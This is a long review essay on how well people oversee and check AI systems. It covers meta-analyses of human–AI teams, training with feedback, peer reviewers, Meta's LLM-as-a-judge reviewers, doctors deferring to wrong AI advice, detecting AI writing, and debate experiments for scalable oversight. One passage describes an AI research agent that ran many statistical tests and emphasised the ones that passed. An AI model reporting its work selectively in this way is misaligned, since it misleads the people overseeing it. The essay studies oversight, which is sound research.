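Most experiments on people working with AI have given participants little chance to learn. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments in 74 papers. It compared each human–AI pair with the person alone or the AI alone, whichever did better, using Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. On average, the pairs did worse than the better partner (*g* = −0.23). They beat the better partner when that was the person (*g* = 0.46) but did worse when it was the AI (*g* = −0.54), which is the situation of someone overseeing a stronger system.

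In an experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, people spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. When classifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at knowing when to overrule the AI.

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue that these results underestimate what people could achieve with practice. They went back to the 74 papers and recorded whether participants had a chance to learn. The typical study had one session of about 30 trials, with no practice beforehand and no outcome feedback. Only ten studies gave outcome feedback in any condition, and only three of those looked at how people's use of the AI changed from trial to trial.

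| Studies with | Results | *g* | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| AI explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| AI explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Berger and colleagues estimate the difference between studies with and without feedback at 0.34, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.69. Among studies that gave participants the AI's explanations, the difference was 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. Among studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. They think explanations help mainly when people can find out whether the AI's answer was right, and so learn which explanations to believe.

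That is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Berger and colleagues list ten feedback studies, and only four of them also gave explanations, so the 24 results in the last row come from four research projects. None of the 74 studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not. Researchers who provide feedback may also choose tasks on which people have something to learn. Berger's team repeated the analysis with each of the other factors that Vaccaro's team had considered, and the direction of the effect stayed the same. They still describe their results as correlational and call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

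They also point out that most studies report an average over all trials, which mixes people's first attempts with their last and so may hide learning. They could follow participants trial by trial in three studies. In those, people learned to side with an AI that outperformed them only when they had informative signals to judge by. This is what we would expect from Kahneman and Klein's first condition.

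However, an overseer can become more accurate by learning to side with a better AI, without getting better at catching its errors. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, and an overseer catches 40% of its errors and rejects 30% of its right answers. Her accuracy is 64%. If feedback teaches her to accept nearly everything, so that she catches only 7% of the errors and rejects 5% of the right answers, her accuracy rises to 77.4%. This would count as successful learning in an experiment that reports only accuracy, and by the measure that Vaccaro and Berger use.

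In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) tried to teach people where an AI fails by having them debug it. The 234 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from an AI that was right on eight of every ten. They judged ten reviews before the training and ten after. During the training, 177 of them worked through eight more reviews in which coloured highlights showed the words behind the AI's verdict. These participants corrected the highlights and said whether the verdict was right, then saw the correct answer and any corrections they had missed. The other 57 judged the same eight reviews without feedback.

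After the training, the people who had debugged the AI were right 63% of the time, down from 67%. They would have scored 80% by always accepting its advice. When they started out wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer 30% of the time, down from 38%. They also got no better at resisting bad advice. When they started out right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 61% of the time, down from 64%.

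He and colleagues suspect that seeing the AI's weaknesses made people rely on it too little. The practice set may have contributed, because the AI was wrong on half of the debugging reviews but only a fifth of the test reviews, the kind of mismatch that Hogarth calls wicked. But participants thought the AI was right about six times in ten both before and after the training. The changes in reliance also didn't differ significantly across the groups, including the one without feedback, so some of the fall may have been due to tiredness or chance. The training included only eight reviews, so the experiment is weak evidence about the effects of training with hundreds.

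### People who judge for a living

Scientists who review manuscripts for journals are a useful comparison because they often judge work they couldn't have produced themselves, and because journals have run randomised trials on them. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) randomly assigned 607 reviewers at the *BMJ*, a medical journal, to a face-to-face course, a self-taught package or no training. Each reviewer received three test papers during the study. The researchers had planted nine major and five minor errors in each paper, so they could estimate the share of errors that reviewers caught.

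Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors (29%) in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. According to ASAPbio, an organisation that promotes changes in scientific publishing, both trained groups found significantly more major errors than the untrained group after training, but the benefit had disappeared six months later. Training also made reviewers more likely to recommend rejection. Since every test paper was badly flawed, the trial can't show whether trained reviewers would also have rejected sound papers more often.

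Other trials support this. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a meta-analysis of four randomised trials with 616 reviewers, found that training had no effect on the quality of reviews, as rated by editors. The trials' results were inconsistent, though, and the pooled estimate was imprecise. In two of the comparisons, the feedback reviewers received was the editor's rating of their review, which is much less informative than learning which errors they had missed.

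Houry, Green and Callaham (2012), in *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?*, tried something closer to an apprenticeship. For four years they randomly assigned new reviewers at an emergency medicine journal to receive either the usual written materials or those materials plus an experienced mentor for their first three reviews. Rohmann, Wülk and colleagues (2026) later reviewed such attempts in *Effectiveness of the researcher-led "Peerspectives" peer review training course on review quality* and concluded that simply pairing novices with experienced reviewers has limited value.

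Rohmann and colleagues tested a much longer course. Eighty doctoral students spent about 18 weeks on lectures, homework and workshops, and worked in small groups to review four manuscripts that the *BMJ* was then considering. Editors who didn't know which reviews came from before the course rated the later ones an average of 0.36 points higher on a five-point scale. The students' confidence in reviewing rose by 1.4 points, also on a five-point scale. The study had no control group, so the students might have improved anyway during a semester of doctoral work. It also didn't show that their reviews after the course were about as good as those of the journal's reviewers.

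Years of ordinary practice may not help. *That Certain Age* (Davis, 2011) describes a study by Michael Callaham and Charles McCulloch of nearly 15,000 reviews that 1,500 people wrote for a medical journal between 1994 and 2008. Editors rated every review out of five. Each reviewer's scores fell by an average of 0.04 points a year, and 92% of reviewers declined. Callaham and McCulloch suggest that senior researchers may have become less able with age or had less time and motivation, and Davis finds the second explanation more convincing. A commenter on the article objects that the ratings measured how helpful a review was, so a busy expert who correctly dismissed a bad paper in two lines would have scored badly. The study therefore doesn't show that reviewers became worse at telling good papers from bad ones, but it suggests that people put less effort into checking as the novelty wears off,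 which could easily happen to AI overseers too.

The journal's average reviewer rating stayed constant even though nearly every reviewer's rating fell, because new recruits scored higher than the people they replaced. We therefore can't use the average rating of a changing workforce to tell whether its members are learning.

This matters for the closest thing to a field study of AI overseers, *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026). The paper describes people at Meta who check whether AI agents have dealt properly with businesses' customers. An AI judge assesses the same conversations separately. If it disagrees with the person, a second reviewer decides, and the most skilled reviewers audit a sample of those decisions.

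Luo and Gao measure reviewers by their net detection rate, which in our terms is the catch rate minus the false override rate, *q* − *f*. In the first section's example, the shop owner's rate rose from 0.35 to 0.58. The Meta reviewers' rate rose by between 0.11 and 0.16 on four measures over four and a half months. That would be a worthwhile gain if practice had caused it.

But a lot else changed at the same time. The company revised its guidelines, trained its reviewers, released new versions of the AI judge and changed the sample that it audited. It also tested reviewers every two weeks on cases with agreed answers, and reassigned reviewers more than 70 times based on the results. Moving weaker reviewers elsewhere would raise the average even if nobody learned anything. Experts also revised some of the reference answers while settling disagreements. Luo and Gao say that their data cannot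 separate these effects.

The improvement also stopped, with the reviewers' scores roughly flat for the next ten weeks. After that, their labels always matched the audit, which Luo and Gao treat as a measurement failure rather than perfect reviewing.

### Practising when nobody knows the answer

All of this training depends on someone knowing the right answer, or at least a better one than the learner's. For an overseer of a stronger AI, right answers are hardest to get where she most needs practice. She can get very little feedback on a long argument that no expert has been able to check, though she can easily get it on school arithmetic, where she catches most errors anyway.

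Chess players learn from programs far stronger than any human, but a player who doubts a program's evaluation of a move can play the game out and see who wins. An overseer who asks an AI whether its own answer was right gets no independent evidence. She could ask a second AI, but her training would then be limited by the accuracy of that AI's answers.

One reply is to practise on solved cases. The shop owner could study disputes that courts have already decided, and a programmer could review code that others have since tested thoroughly. Meta does something similar by adding cases with agreed answers to its reviewers' normal work without telling them. Some evidence from Hogarth and colleagues is encouraging. People became quite accurate on probability problems they usually get wrong after researchers let them watch simulated outcomes of chance processes one after another.

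The simulations worked because the researchers knew how the chance processes behaved. Solved cases leave out the problems people haven't solved, and an AI's errors on those problems may look different. Habits such as checking whether a source supports a claim might carry over, if people remember to use them. But knowing that a chatbot gets amended contract law wrong probably won't help people spot its mistakes about surgery.

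Planting errors avoids part of the problem. If a mathematician puts an error into one step of a correct proof, she knows where it is, and a trainee who misses it can learn from that. But someone must already know that the original proof was correct. Otherwise, a trainee who finds a real error that nobody planted will be told it was a false alarm.

Planted errors may also be the wrong kind to practise on. People can be good at spotting one kind of flaw and poor at spotting others. More than 60% of the *BMJ* reviewers caught biased randomisation, the error they spotted most often, but they missed most of the other errors. An AI's real mistakes are also likely to be more convincing than planted ones, because training that rewards the answers raters like removes only the mistakes that raters notice. Practising on errors that a model made and someone later discovered would avoid some of these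 problems.

The remaining option is to wait for the outcome. When a program crashes, a patient recovers or a court rules on a contract, the overseer learns something that perhaps no expert could have told her beforehand. But Larrick and Feiler say in *Expertise in Decision Making* that expertise depends on immediate and accurate feedback, and outcomes like these are often neither. A patient may recover despite bad advice. By the time a court rules, the company may have replaced the model, and what the overseer learned about the old model's behavior may not apply to the new one.

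Delayed outcomes are also missing for some cases. If a company runs only the programs that its overseer accepts, she will eventually learn which of those were faulty, but not which of the programs she rejected were good. This is the reverse of the shop owner's problem with the lawyer. The company could test a random sample of the rejected programs in a safe environment, which would cost money but give her feedback on both kinds of mistake.

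In the *BMJ* trial, training did carry over to a new paper with planted errors, but not for long. It is harder to know whether skill would carry over from solved problems to ones the overseer couldn't solve, but researchers could test this without waiting for superhuman AI. They could randomly choose some people to get feedback on several hundred AI answers about contract law and give the others none. Months later, they would test how well both groups judged the same AI's answers to new questions about contract law and surgery, without feedback. If the trained group caught more errors only in contract law, it had probably learned about the subject or the AI's mistakes in it. If it also caught more errors in surgery, without rejecting more right answers, it had learned something that might still be useful on problems where nobody can supply the answers.

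## Knowledge of the subject and knowledge of how AI goes wrong

A contract lawyer who has never used a chatbot might remember the exception for merchants when checking the shop owner's answer about the chairs. A copywriter who uses chatbots all day but knows no law may have noticed that they often state a general rule and leave out its exceptions, so he would ask about exceptions. The lawyer is relying on subject knowledge and the copywriter on output familiarity. Overseers have limited time to learn, so it matters which errors each kind of knowledge catches.

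### What a search can't replace

Rein, Hou and colleagues (2023) tested the value of subject knowledge with *GPQA*, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote the questions so that the answers would be hard to look up. Other people with a doctorate in the same field, or working towards one, got 65% right, or 74% excluding clear mistakes they recognised afterwards. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, compared with 25% for guessing, even though they could use the web freely and spent more than half an hour per question on average.

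Searching helped these non-experts very little, presumably because they lacked the background to interpret what they found. Rein's team built the test for research on scalable oversight. GPT-4 scored only 39% at the time, but the team wanted questions on which even clever, diligent non-experts could not check a better model's answers.

Such models now exist, and they have overtaken the experts too. Developers mostly report scores on a subset of 198 questions that the experts agreed on and most non-experts got wrong. Leading models have scored above 90% on this subset since late 2025. A physicist could still usefully check such a model if she overruled it only where she was more likely to be right. GPQA doesn't show whether experts know when that is, because its participants answered questions themselves and never judged an AI's answer.

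### Doctors reading an AI's diagnosis

Many of the experiments that compare experts with novices come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed the suggestions they saw came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. They made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

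| | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |
| Accepting every suggestion | 100% | 0% | 70% |

The last column is a rough calculation that applies the two rates to the 40 later mammograms, 70% of which came with a correct suggestion.

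The three groups of radiologists did about equally well when the AI's suggestion was right, so a trial with a faultless AI would have found almost no benefit from experience. When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still got more than half of those mammograms wrong. Overall, they did only about as well as someone who accepted every suggestion.

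*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025) tested people who were further apart in knowledge. 623 lay people and 153 primary care doctors judged images of skin conditions with several kinds of AI explanation. According to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account by the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, explanations written by a language model improved lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. The doctors' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing rationale.

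The comparison between the two groups is rough because their tasks differed. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that lay people only had to say whether a mole was cancerous, while doctors had to work out which diseases an image might show. Comparing the doctors with medical students is more informative because both did the same diagnostic task. The students deferred noticeably more to wrong advice. They had studied medicine but had seen far fewer patients, so some of the doctors' resistance probably came from clinical practice rather than study.

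Xu's explanation is that a doctor already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI's reasons against it, while a lay person uses those reasons to form an opinion. This fits another of the study's findings, that doctors who saw the AI's suggestion before making their own diagnosis deferred to it more, especially when it came with a written explanation.

Beginners may not benefit from correct explanations. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading explanations significantly lowered the students' accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation.

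### How experts lose what they know

Forming an opinion first doesn't fully protect experts either. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw an AI's answer with the sources it cited, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

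The paper's counts imply that the AI was more accurate than that. It was right in 644 of the 736 cases (87.5%), so the doctors would have scored higher by always accepting its answer. In the 92 cases where it was wrong, the doctors gave the right answer 48 times (52%) before they saw the AI's answer, but only 31 times afterwards, a catch rate of 34%. Their false override rate was about 10%. With an AI this accurate, the catch rate would have to be seven times the false override rate to break even.

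Doctors mostly gave up right answers when they thought a source supported the AI. They kept their own right answer in only 8 of 23 cases when they judged that at least one source supported the AI's wrong answer, compared with 23 of 25 when they judged that none did. Chanda and colleagues didn't assign the sources at random, and a doctor who already believed the AI's answer may have read its sources generously. The pattern still resembles the shop owner's search for the general rule on offers, where accurate pages would have made her more confident in a wrong conclusion.

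Experts can also make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises earlier research in which experts tended to discount even good AI advice, while novices followed bad advice. In one study it cites, experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis. Subject knowledge could therefore raise both the catch rate and the false override rate. Dratsch's very experienced radiologists didn't show this pattern, and did slightly better than the others when the suggestion was right.

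There is less evidence from ordinary hospital work. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* describes a pilot on 100 hospital admissions, in which a model drafted summaries of patients' stays. Residents, who are doctors in training, edited a smaller share of the AI's summaries than of those written by physicians. Senior doctors who reviewed the notes found more inaccuracies in those that began as AI drafts. The residents may have missed errors that the senior doctors could see. But experience wasn't the only difference between the two groups, because the senior doctors' job was to review the notes, while the residents needed to finish them.

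### Errors that experts can't see from the page

Machine-learning researchers did much worse than these doctors at finding errors in a paper about an AI's research. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), by Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, describes an AI system that runs long scientific investigations. The team produced a paper from one of the system's projects, on predicting how mutations affect proteins, and planted 36 errors in it that misrepresented what the code or logs showed. They then randomly split eight machine-learning researchers into two groups of four and gave everyone an hour to review the paper.

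One group had the paper and the code but no AI tools. The group reported 21 problems, one of which matched a planted error. The other group also had the full project records and an "audit agent", an AI that could search those records and answer questions about them. This group reported 33 problems, 14 of which matched planted errors. People in the first group found an average of 0.25 of the 36 planted errors each, compared with 3.5 in the second group.

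Both groups were experts, so the difference between their results comes from the audit agent and the extra records. The first group's result matters more here because it shows how little subject knowledge achieved alone. Someone who understands machine learning can notice that a method is unsuitable, but she can catch a plausible false number only by finding the true one. An hour isn't long enough to check every number in a paper against a large body of code.

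Queen's team made the test hard by removing the errors they expected to be easy to spot. Their scoring gave no credit for real flaws that nobody had planted, and an AI had written the paper, so some of the first group's 20 unmatched reports may well have been correct. With four people in each group, the exact averages mean little, but the first group's near-total failure is hard to explain by chance alone.

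### People who recognise AI writing

Output familiarity is harder to study, and the clearest results concern a different task, telling AI writing from human writing. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid nine people to read non-fiction articles and say whether a person or an AI had written each one. Half the articles came from American newspapers and magazines, and a model wrote the other half from the same titles and subtitles.

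Four of the nine either never used language models or used them only for things other than writing. In the first batch of 60 articles, they labelled 57% of the AI articles as AI, but also about 52% of the human ones, which is little better than guessing. The other five often used models for writing or editing. They identified 93% of the AI articles and mislabelled about 4% of the human ones. They received no training and never learned which of their answers were wrong. Over five batches, or 300 articles, their majority vote was wrong only once.

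Both groups looked at vocabulary, but the frequent users looked for particular words that the models overused, such as "testament" and "crucial". The others treated any unusual word, or a neutral tone, as a sign of AI. They also expected AI to make more grammatical mistakes than humans, when it actually made fewer. The frequent users also noticed larger patterns, such as formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings.

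Paraphrasing the AI articles made almost no difference to the frequent users' accuracy. As a group, they classified all 60 articles in that batch correctly. Some automatic detectors did far worse. One detected all of GPT-4o's articles before paraphrasing but only 60% afterward.

Individual frequent users were less reliable when the model changed. One had never used Claude and relied heavily on vocabulary. When Claude had written the AI articles, this person found 80% of them, down from 97% with GPT-4o, and mislabeled 30% of the human articles as AI-written, up from none. Another, who relied too much on informality as a sign of a human author, found 93% of the paraphrased GPT-4o articles but only 17% of those by o1-Pro, a newer model. When o1-Pro had instructions to sound human, this person found none. The other four still did well with o1-Pro, so a small team could remain reliable after a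 change of model that makes one member unreliable.

Russell and colleagues also compiled the frequent users' cues into a written guide and gave it to language models. With the guide, GPT-4o found 80% of the o1-Pro articles, up from 57%, but o1's rate fell from 40% to 13%. People might use such a guide better than o1 did, but the result suggests that a list of cues may not contain everything the frequent users knew.

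### Choosing good detectors and training them

Russell's team noticed that one person who edited AI text every day was nearly perfect at detecting it, and then recruited four more people with similar backgrounds. Daily use may have taught these people what AI writing looks like. But people who write for a living might have a good ear for prose to begin with, and they also have reasons to use ChatGPT. A company could safely conclude that it should hire people like these five, but not that a year of using ChatGPT would make its other staff as good.

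*All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021) directly tested whether training helps people distinguish GPT-3's writing from human writing. Untrained people did no better than chance. Three quick kinds of training, using detailed instructions, annotated examples, or human and AI texts side by side, raised accuracy to 55% at best, and the gain wasn't consistent across stories, news and recipes. That is a small improvement, but the training was brief and many of the participants had probably never used a language model.

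Longer practice may help more. In *Real or Fake Text?* (2022), Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues studied players of an online game who had to find the sentence where a model took over from a human author. The players differed widely in skill, and they improved over time when given suitable incentives. The study followed the same people as they practised, so it is better evidence of learning than a comparison between frequent users and everyone else.

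In *M4* (2023), Wang, Mansurov and colleagues asked six language-technology researchers to identify ChatGPT's answers to questions from Reddit. Their accuracy also varied widely, from 41% to 94%. The most accurate researcher was very familiar with how language models generate text, while the only native English speaker did worse than some of the others. But each person judged only about 17 answers, so chance could easily have moved any one score by ten points.

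Even a perfect detector of AI writing might be a poor overseer. The shop owner already knows that a chatbot wrote her legal advice, but she needs to know whether the advice is true. In Russell's experiment, a detector got full credit for identifying an AI article whether or not its facts were right. Noticing the word "crucial" helps with oversight only if the word is more common in wrong AI answers than in right ones, and none of these studies tested that.

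More relevant training would teach people about the mistakes models make. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour AI course covering what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. The doctors then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

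The doctors who received the faulty recommendations scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss was probably larger among those who did.

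The doctors in the trial still lost 14 points despite their subject knowledge and 20 hours of training. The trial can't show whether the course helped, because every doctor had taken it. Untrained doctors might also have lost 14 points, or they might have lost 25.

### What experienced users of coding agents do

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic analysed how people supervise Claude Code, its programming agent. Users can approve each action before the agent takes it, or let the agent act without asking. New users let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the agent's work in response to one message), compared with 5% for new users.

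Experienced users can interrupt an agent more often than new users without catching more errors. A new user who approves every step can refuse a bad action before it happens, and a refusal doesn't count as an interruption. Suppose the agent makes a mistake in 10 of every 100 turns. A new user refuses four of the bad actions and interrupts five times, once because of a mistake, so she stops five mistakes. An experienced user lets the agent act without approving each step and interrupts nine times, four of them because of mistakes, so he stops four.

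People also interrupt for reasons unrelated to mistakes, such as to add a detail they forgot or because they changed their minds. Experienced users may set harder tasks, on which the agent goes wrong more often. And the people who reach 750 sessions are those who didn't give up after ten, so they may have supervised differently from the start. To find out whether experience helps, researchers would need to know how many mistakes the agent made and how many the users let through, which a count of interruptions doesn't show.

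The data suggest that experienced users stop checking every step and instead watch for signs of trouble. They may be making good use of output familiarity, if they have learned which signs matter, or they may have become complacent because the agent usually works.

### Experts who redid the grading

People who know the subject but not the AI system tend to check everything. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops with 12 people who had graded student work in psychology or computer science. They had 20 minutes and a sample solution to check the points that a model, o4-mini, had awarded to 82 student answers. Almost none of them had used AI for grading before.

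Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their points with the AI's. They had less than 15 seconds per answer, so they couldn't finish, and they found the work frustrating. One said the layout of the answers made them fall back into old grading habits. Another found it hard to concentrate on overseeing the system with so little information about it.

After reflecting, the participants proposed checking only some of the answers: those with full marks or none, unusual ones they expected the AI to struggle with, and those where losing a few points would fail the student. Several groups wanted to see how confident the AI was so they could start where it was least sure. These plans all require some knowledge of where the AI goes wrong, and the participants were guessing at that. Faas and colleagues didn't measure how many grading errors anyone caught, so we don't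 know whether the selective plans would have worked better than regrading.

A grader who marks an answer before looking at the AI's points can compare them with her own opinion, which seems to have protected the doctors in Xu's study. But regrading every answer this way takes as long as grading without an AI. A sensible compromise would be to regrade a random sample blind, learn from the results where the AI makes mistakes, and then concentrate on similar answers. The graders would be using their subject knowledge to gain output familiarity.

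### Which knowledge catches which errors

Another project in Queen's paper contained an error that took subject knowledge to spot. The AI was looking for paralogs, genes that arose as copies of the same ancestral gene. It grouped genes by the first letters of their names, so it treated all genes whose names begin with "CD" as one family. A biologist should recognise this as nonsense, because those letters label molecules on the surface of cells, whether or not their genes are related. A heavy user of AI who knew no biology would probably have missed it.

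But a computational biologist was directing that project, and no one found the mistake until someone audited the records afterwards. Subject knowledge can't help an overseer who doesn't look at the faulty step, and a long AI project has too many steps for anyone to look at them all.

Familiarity with AI output can help an overseer choose what to check. The same AI often ran large numbers of statistical tests and emphasised the results that passed, as if it had set out to test only those. An overseer who had noticed this habit once could look for it as easily in astronomy as in biology. Similarly, someone who had seen chatbots fail on recently amended Indian contract law would know to check the date of any statute a chatbot relied on, in India or elsewhere. She would still need a lawyer or an up-to-date text to find out whether the law had changed.

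Neither kind of knowledge helps much in catching a false number that looks plausible, as the reviewers who had only the paper and the code found. Spotting one requires access to the records and a quick way to search them.

The evidence for the two kinds of knowledge is uneven. In medicine, people who knew more about the subject were better at resisting wrong answers, but these were differences between people, and nobody showed that teaching an overseer the subject would have the same effect. The strong results on familiarity with AI output are about recognising AI writing, and its value for finding errors is mostly inferred. This familiarity is also more likely than subject knowledge to go out of date, as it did for the reader who could recognise GPT-4o's articles but not o1-Pro's.

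Knowledge of the subject and knowledge of how AI goes wrong should work best together. If the copywriter asked about exceptions, the chatbot might mention the one for merchants, and he could confirm it by reading the statute. But if the chatbot told him there were no exceptions, he would need the lawyer to catch the error.

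## Practice at judging debates

The copywriter needs the lawyer because nobody else contradicts the chatbot. Debate provides that contradiction by having two experts or AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do. If a second chatbot had to argue that the wholesaler could not withdraw his offer, it would have good reason to find the section on firm offers and show it to the shop owner.

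Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a way to supervise AI in 2018. They hoped lying would be harder than refuting a lie, so that an AI trained to win debates would learn to tell the truth. But a refutation only works if the judge notices it, and people might get better at noticing with practice.

### One debate, step by step

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested debate at New York University in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Nineteen people, including twelve members of the university's debate team and six of the researchers, took turns as debaters and judges. The questions came from QuALITY, the collection of long stories that Bowman's participants had five minutes to search. This time the judges never saw the story. The debaters had read it, and could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 of quotation. The software highlighted genuine quotations,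 so the judges knew they weren't made up.

In one debate, the question was why Pashkov, a Soviet spy, sold small arms to two Cubans. The right answer was that he wanted a scapegoat for his own plans, and the wrong one was that he wanted the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans. The judge began by giving each answer a 50% chance of being right.

The honest debater opened with a passage in which the Cubans, now under arrest, complain that a "fat little Russian" framed them. The dishonest debater quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The judge lowered the probability of the right answer to 30%, wrongly objecting that the honest debater's evidence didn't mention arms. The judge also asked for proof that the fat little Russian was Pashkov, and told the dishonest debater to quote the whole conversation about the sale.

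The honest debater pointed out the judge's mistake and quoted Pashkov calling himself short and fat. The judge moved to 60% and asked how Pashkov had framed the Cubans. The honest debater then quoted the passage where Pashkov leaves an invoice in a stolen car. He had taken the invoice from the Cubans. Meanwhile, the dishonest debater quoted more of the conversation, as the judge had demanded, and the quote included Pashkov pocketing that invoice. The judge ended the debate at 99%, noting that the dishonest debater hadn't contested any of the later evidence.

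Michael and colleagues ranked the judges by their average score under this rule:

score = log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

Here *p* is the judge's final probability for the right answer, and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Scores can't rise above zero. The judge in this debate asked for two more rounds after the opening statements, so the score was log₂(0.99) − 0.10, or about −0.11. (It would be −0.16 if the judge's turn before the opening statements also counts.) If the judge had stopped after the opening statements, with 30% on the right answer, the score would have been −1.74. A judge who stops at the start with 50% on each answer scores −1.

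Another judge got the same question in a consultancy, where a single expert argues for one answer and has the wrong one half the time. This consultant was arguing for the wrong answer. The judge asked what a dishonest debater would say for the other side, and later asked for the first and last 500 characters of the story. The consultant complied, and even mentioned that the Cubans had been caught with arms, but never said that Pashkov had planted the invoice. After eleven speeches, the judge assigned the right answer a probability of 40%, for a score of about −1.82.

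Michael and colleagues picked these two transcripts because the contrast was so clear, but the averages point the same way.

| | Sessions | Judge's accuracy | Average rounds | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Human consultant | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| Debate between copies of GPT-4 | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 as consultant | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

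Judges were more accurate with human debaters than with human consultants (p = 0.04), and needed fewer rounds. With GPT-4, there was no detectable difference between debate and consultancy. GPT-4 debated badly. On the question about Pashkov, for example, both copies relied on the same quotation, and the judge was still at 50% after four rounds. GPT-4 was also less convincing than people when arguing for the wrong answer as a consultant. Judges still chose the right answer 87% of the time with GPT-4, compared with 60% with a person.

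### How much the ten-point difference proves

One critic of the study was unimpressed by the main result. Only one of the six pairwise differences in accuracy between the four conditions was significant (p = 0.04), and the researchers hadn't corrected for multiple comparisons. The critic was already sceptical of debate but had still expected a larger effect.

The researchers replied that they had planned to focus on comparing human debate with human consultancy, because they expected the two to give different results when the experts were skilled. They would have liked more data, but each human debate took about two person-hours. They also thought their design made it hard for debate to show a large benefit, because the debaters' only advantage over the judge was having spent half an hour reading a story, and a persistent judge can get a lot of information out of a consultant.

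If the comparison was planned, it doesn't need the correction, but the evidence is still weak because a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from about zero to 21 percentage points. The benefit from debate could be large or almost zero, and we need other experiments to help tell which.

The two sides also disagreed about what the remaining errors mean. The researchers attributed most of the gap between 84% and 100% accuracy to silly mistakes by judges and debaters, and to some faulty questions. One of them guessed that more careful judges could reach at least 90%. As evidence, they pointed to the two best judges, who together judged 36 human debates and got every one right.

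Both judges were members of the research team who knew the procedure intimately and presumably cared about doing it well. Luck may also have helped. If each judged 18 debates, someone with the group's average accuracy would have about a 4% chance of a perfect record, and these were the best two of a larger group. Their record suggests that very good judging is possible, but we can't tell whether practice, care or talent produced it.

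### Feedback without a learning curve

The judges had unusually good conditions for learning. After every session, Michael and colleagues showed them the correct answer so that they could adjust their strategy, and the judges wrote down why they had been right or wrong. The group also met regularly to review sessions that had gone badly. Data collection lasted from February to August 2023.

Yet Michael and colleagues report no analysis of whether the judges improved over those months, and their data could support only a crude one. If we split the 154 human debates into an earlier and a later half, the difference in accuracy would have to be about 12 percentage points to reach twice its standard error. The participants also changed over time, so a rise in accuracy might come from new judges or better debaters.

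Practice may have affected the comparison between debate and consultancy. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy only in June, and AI debaters in July. When the regular meetings began, participants had plenty of experience with human debates but were still getting used to consultants and AI. Some of debate's advantage could come from judges having practised it more. On the other hand, judges had more experience overall by the time they faced consultants. The result held after allowing for differences between judges, but that check doesn't account for how much practice each judge had.

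### Which mistakes a better judge would avoid

Michael and colleagues read every human session in which the judge got the answer wrong and recorded the causes. An error could have several, so the columns below add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of the mistake | Debates | Consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| Judge missed a clear argument for the right answer | 38% | 20% |
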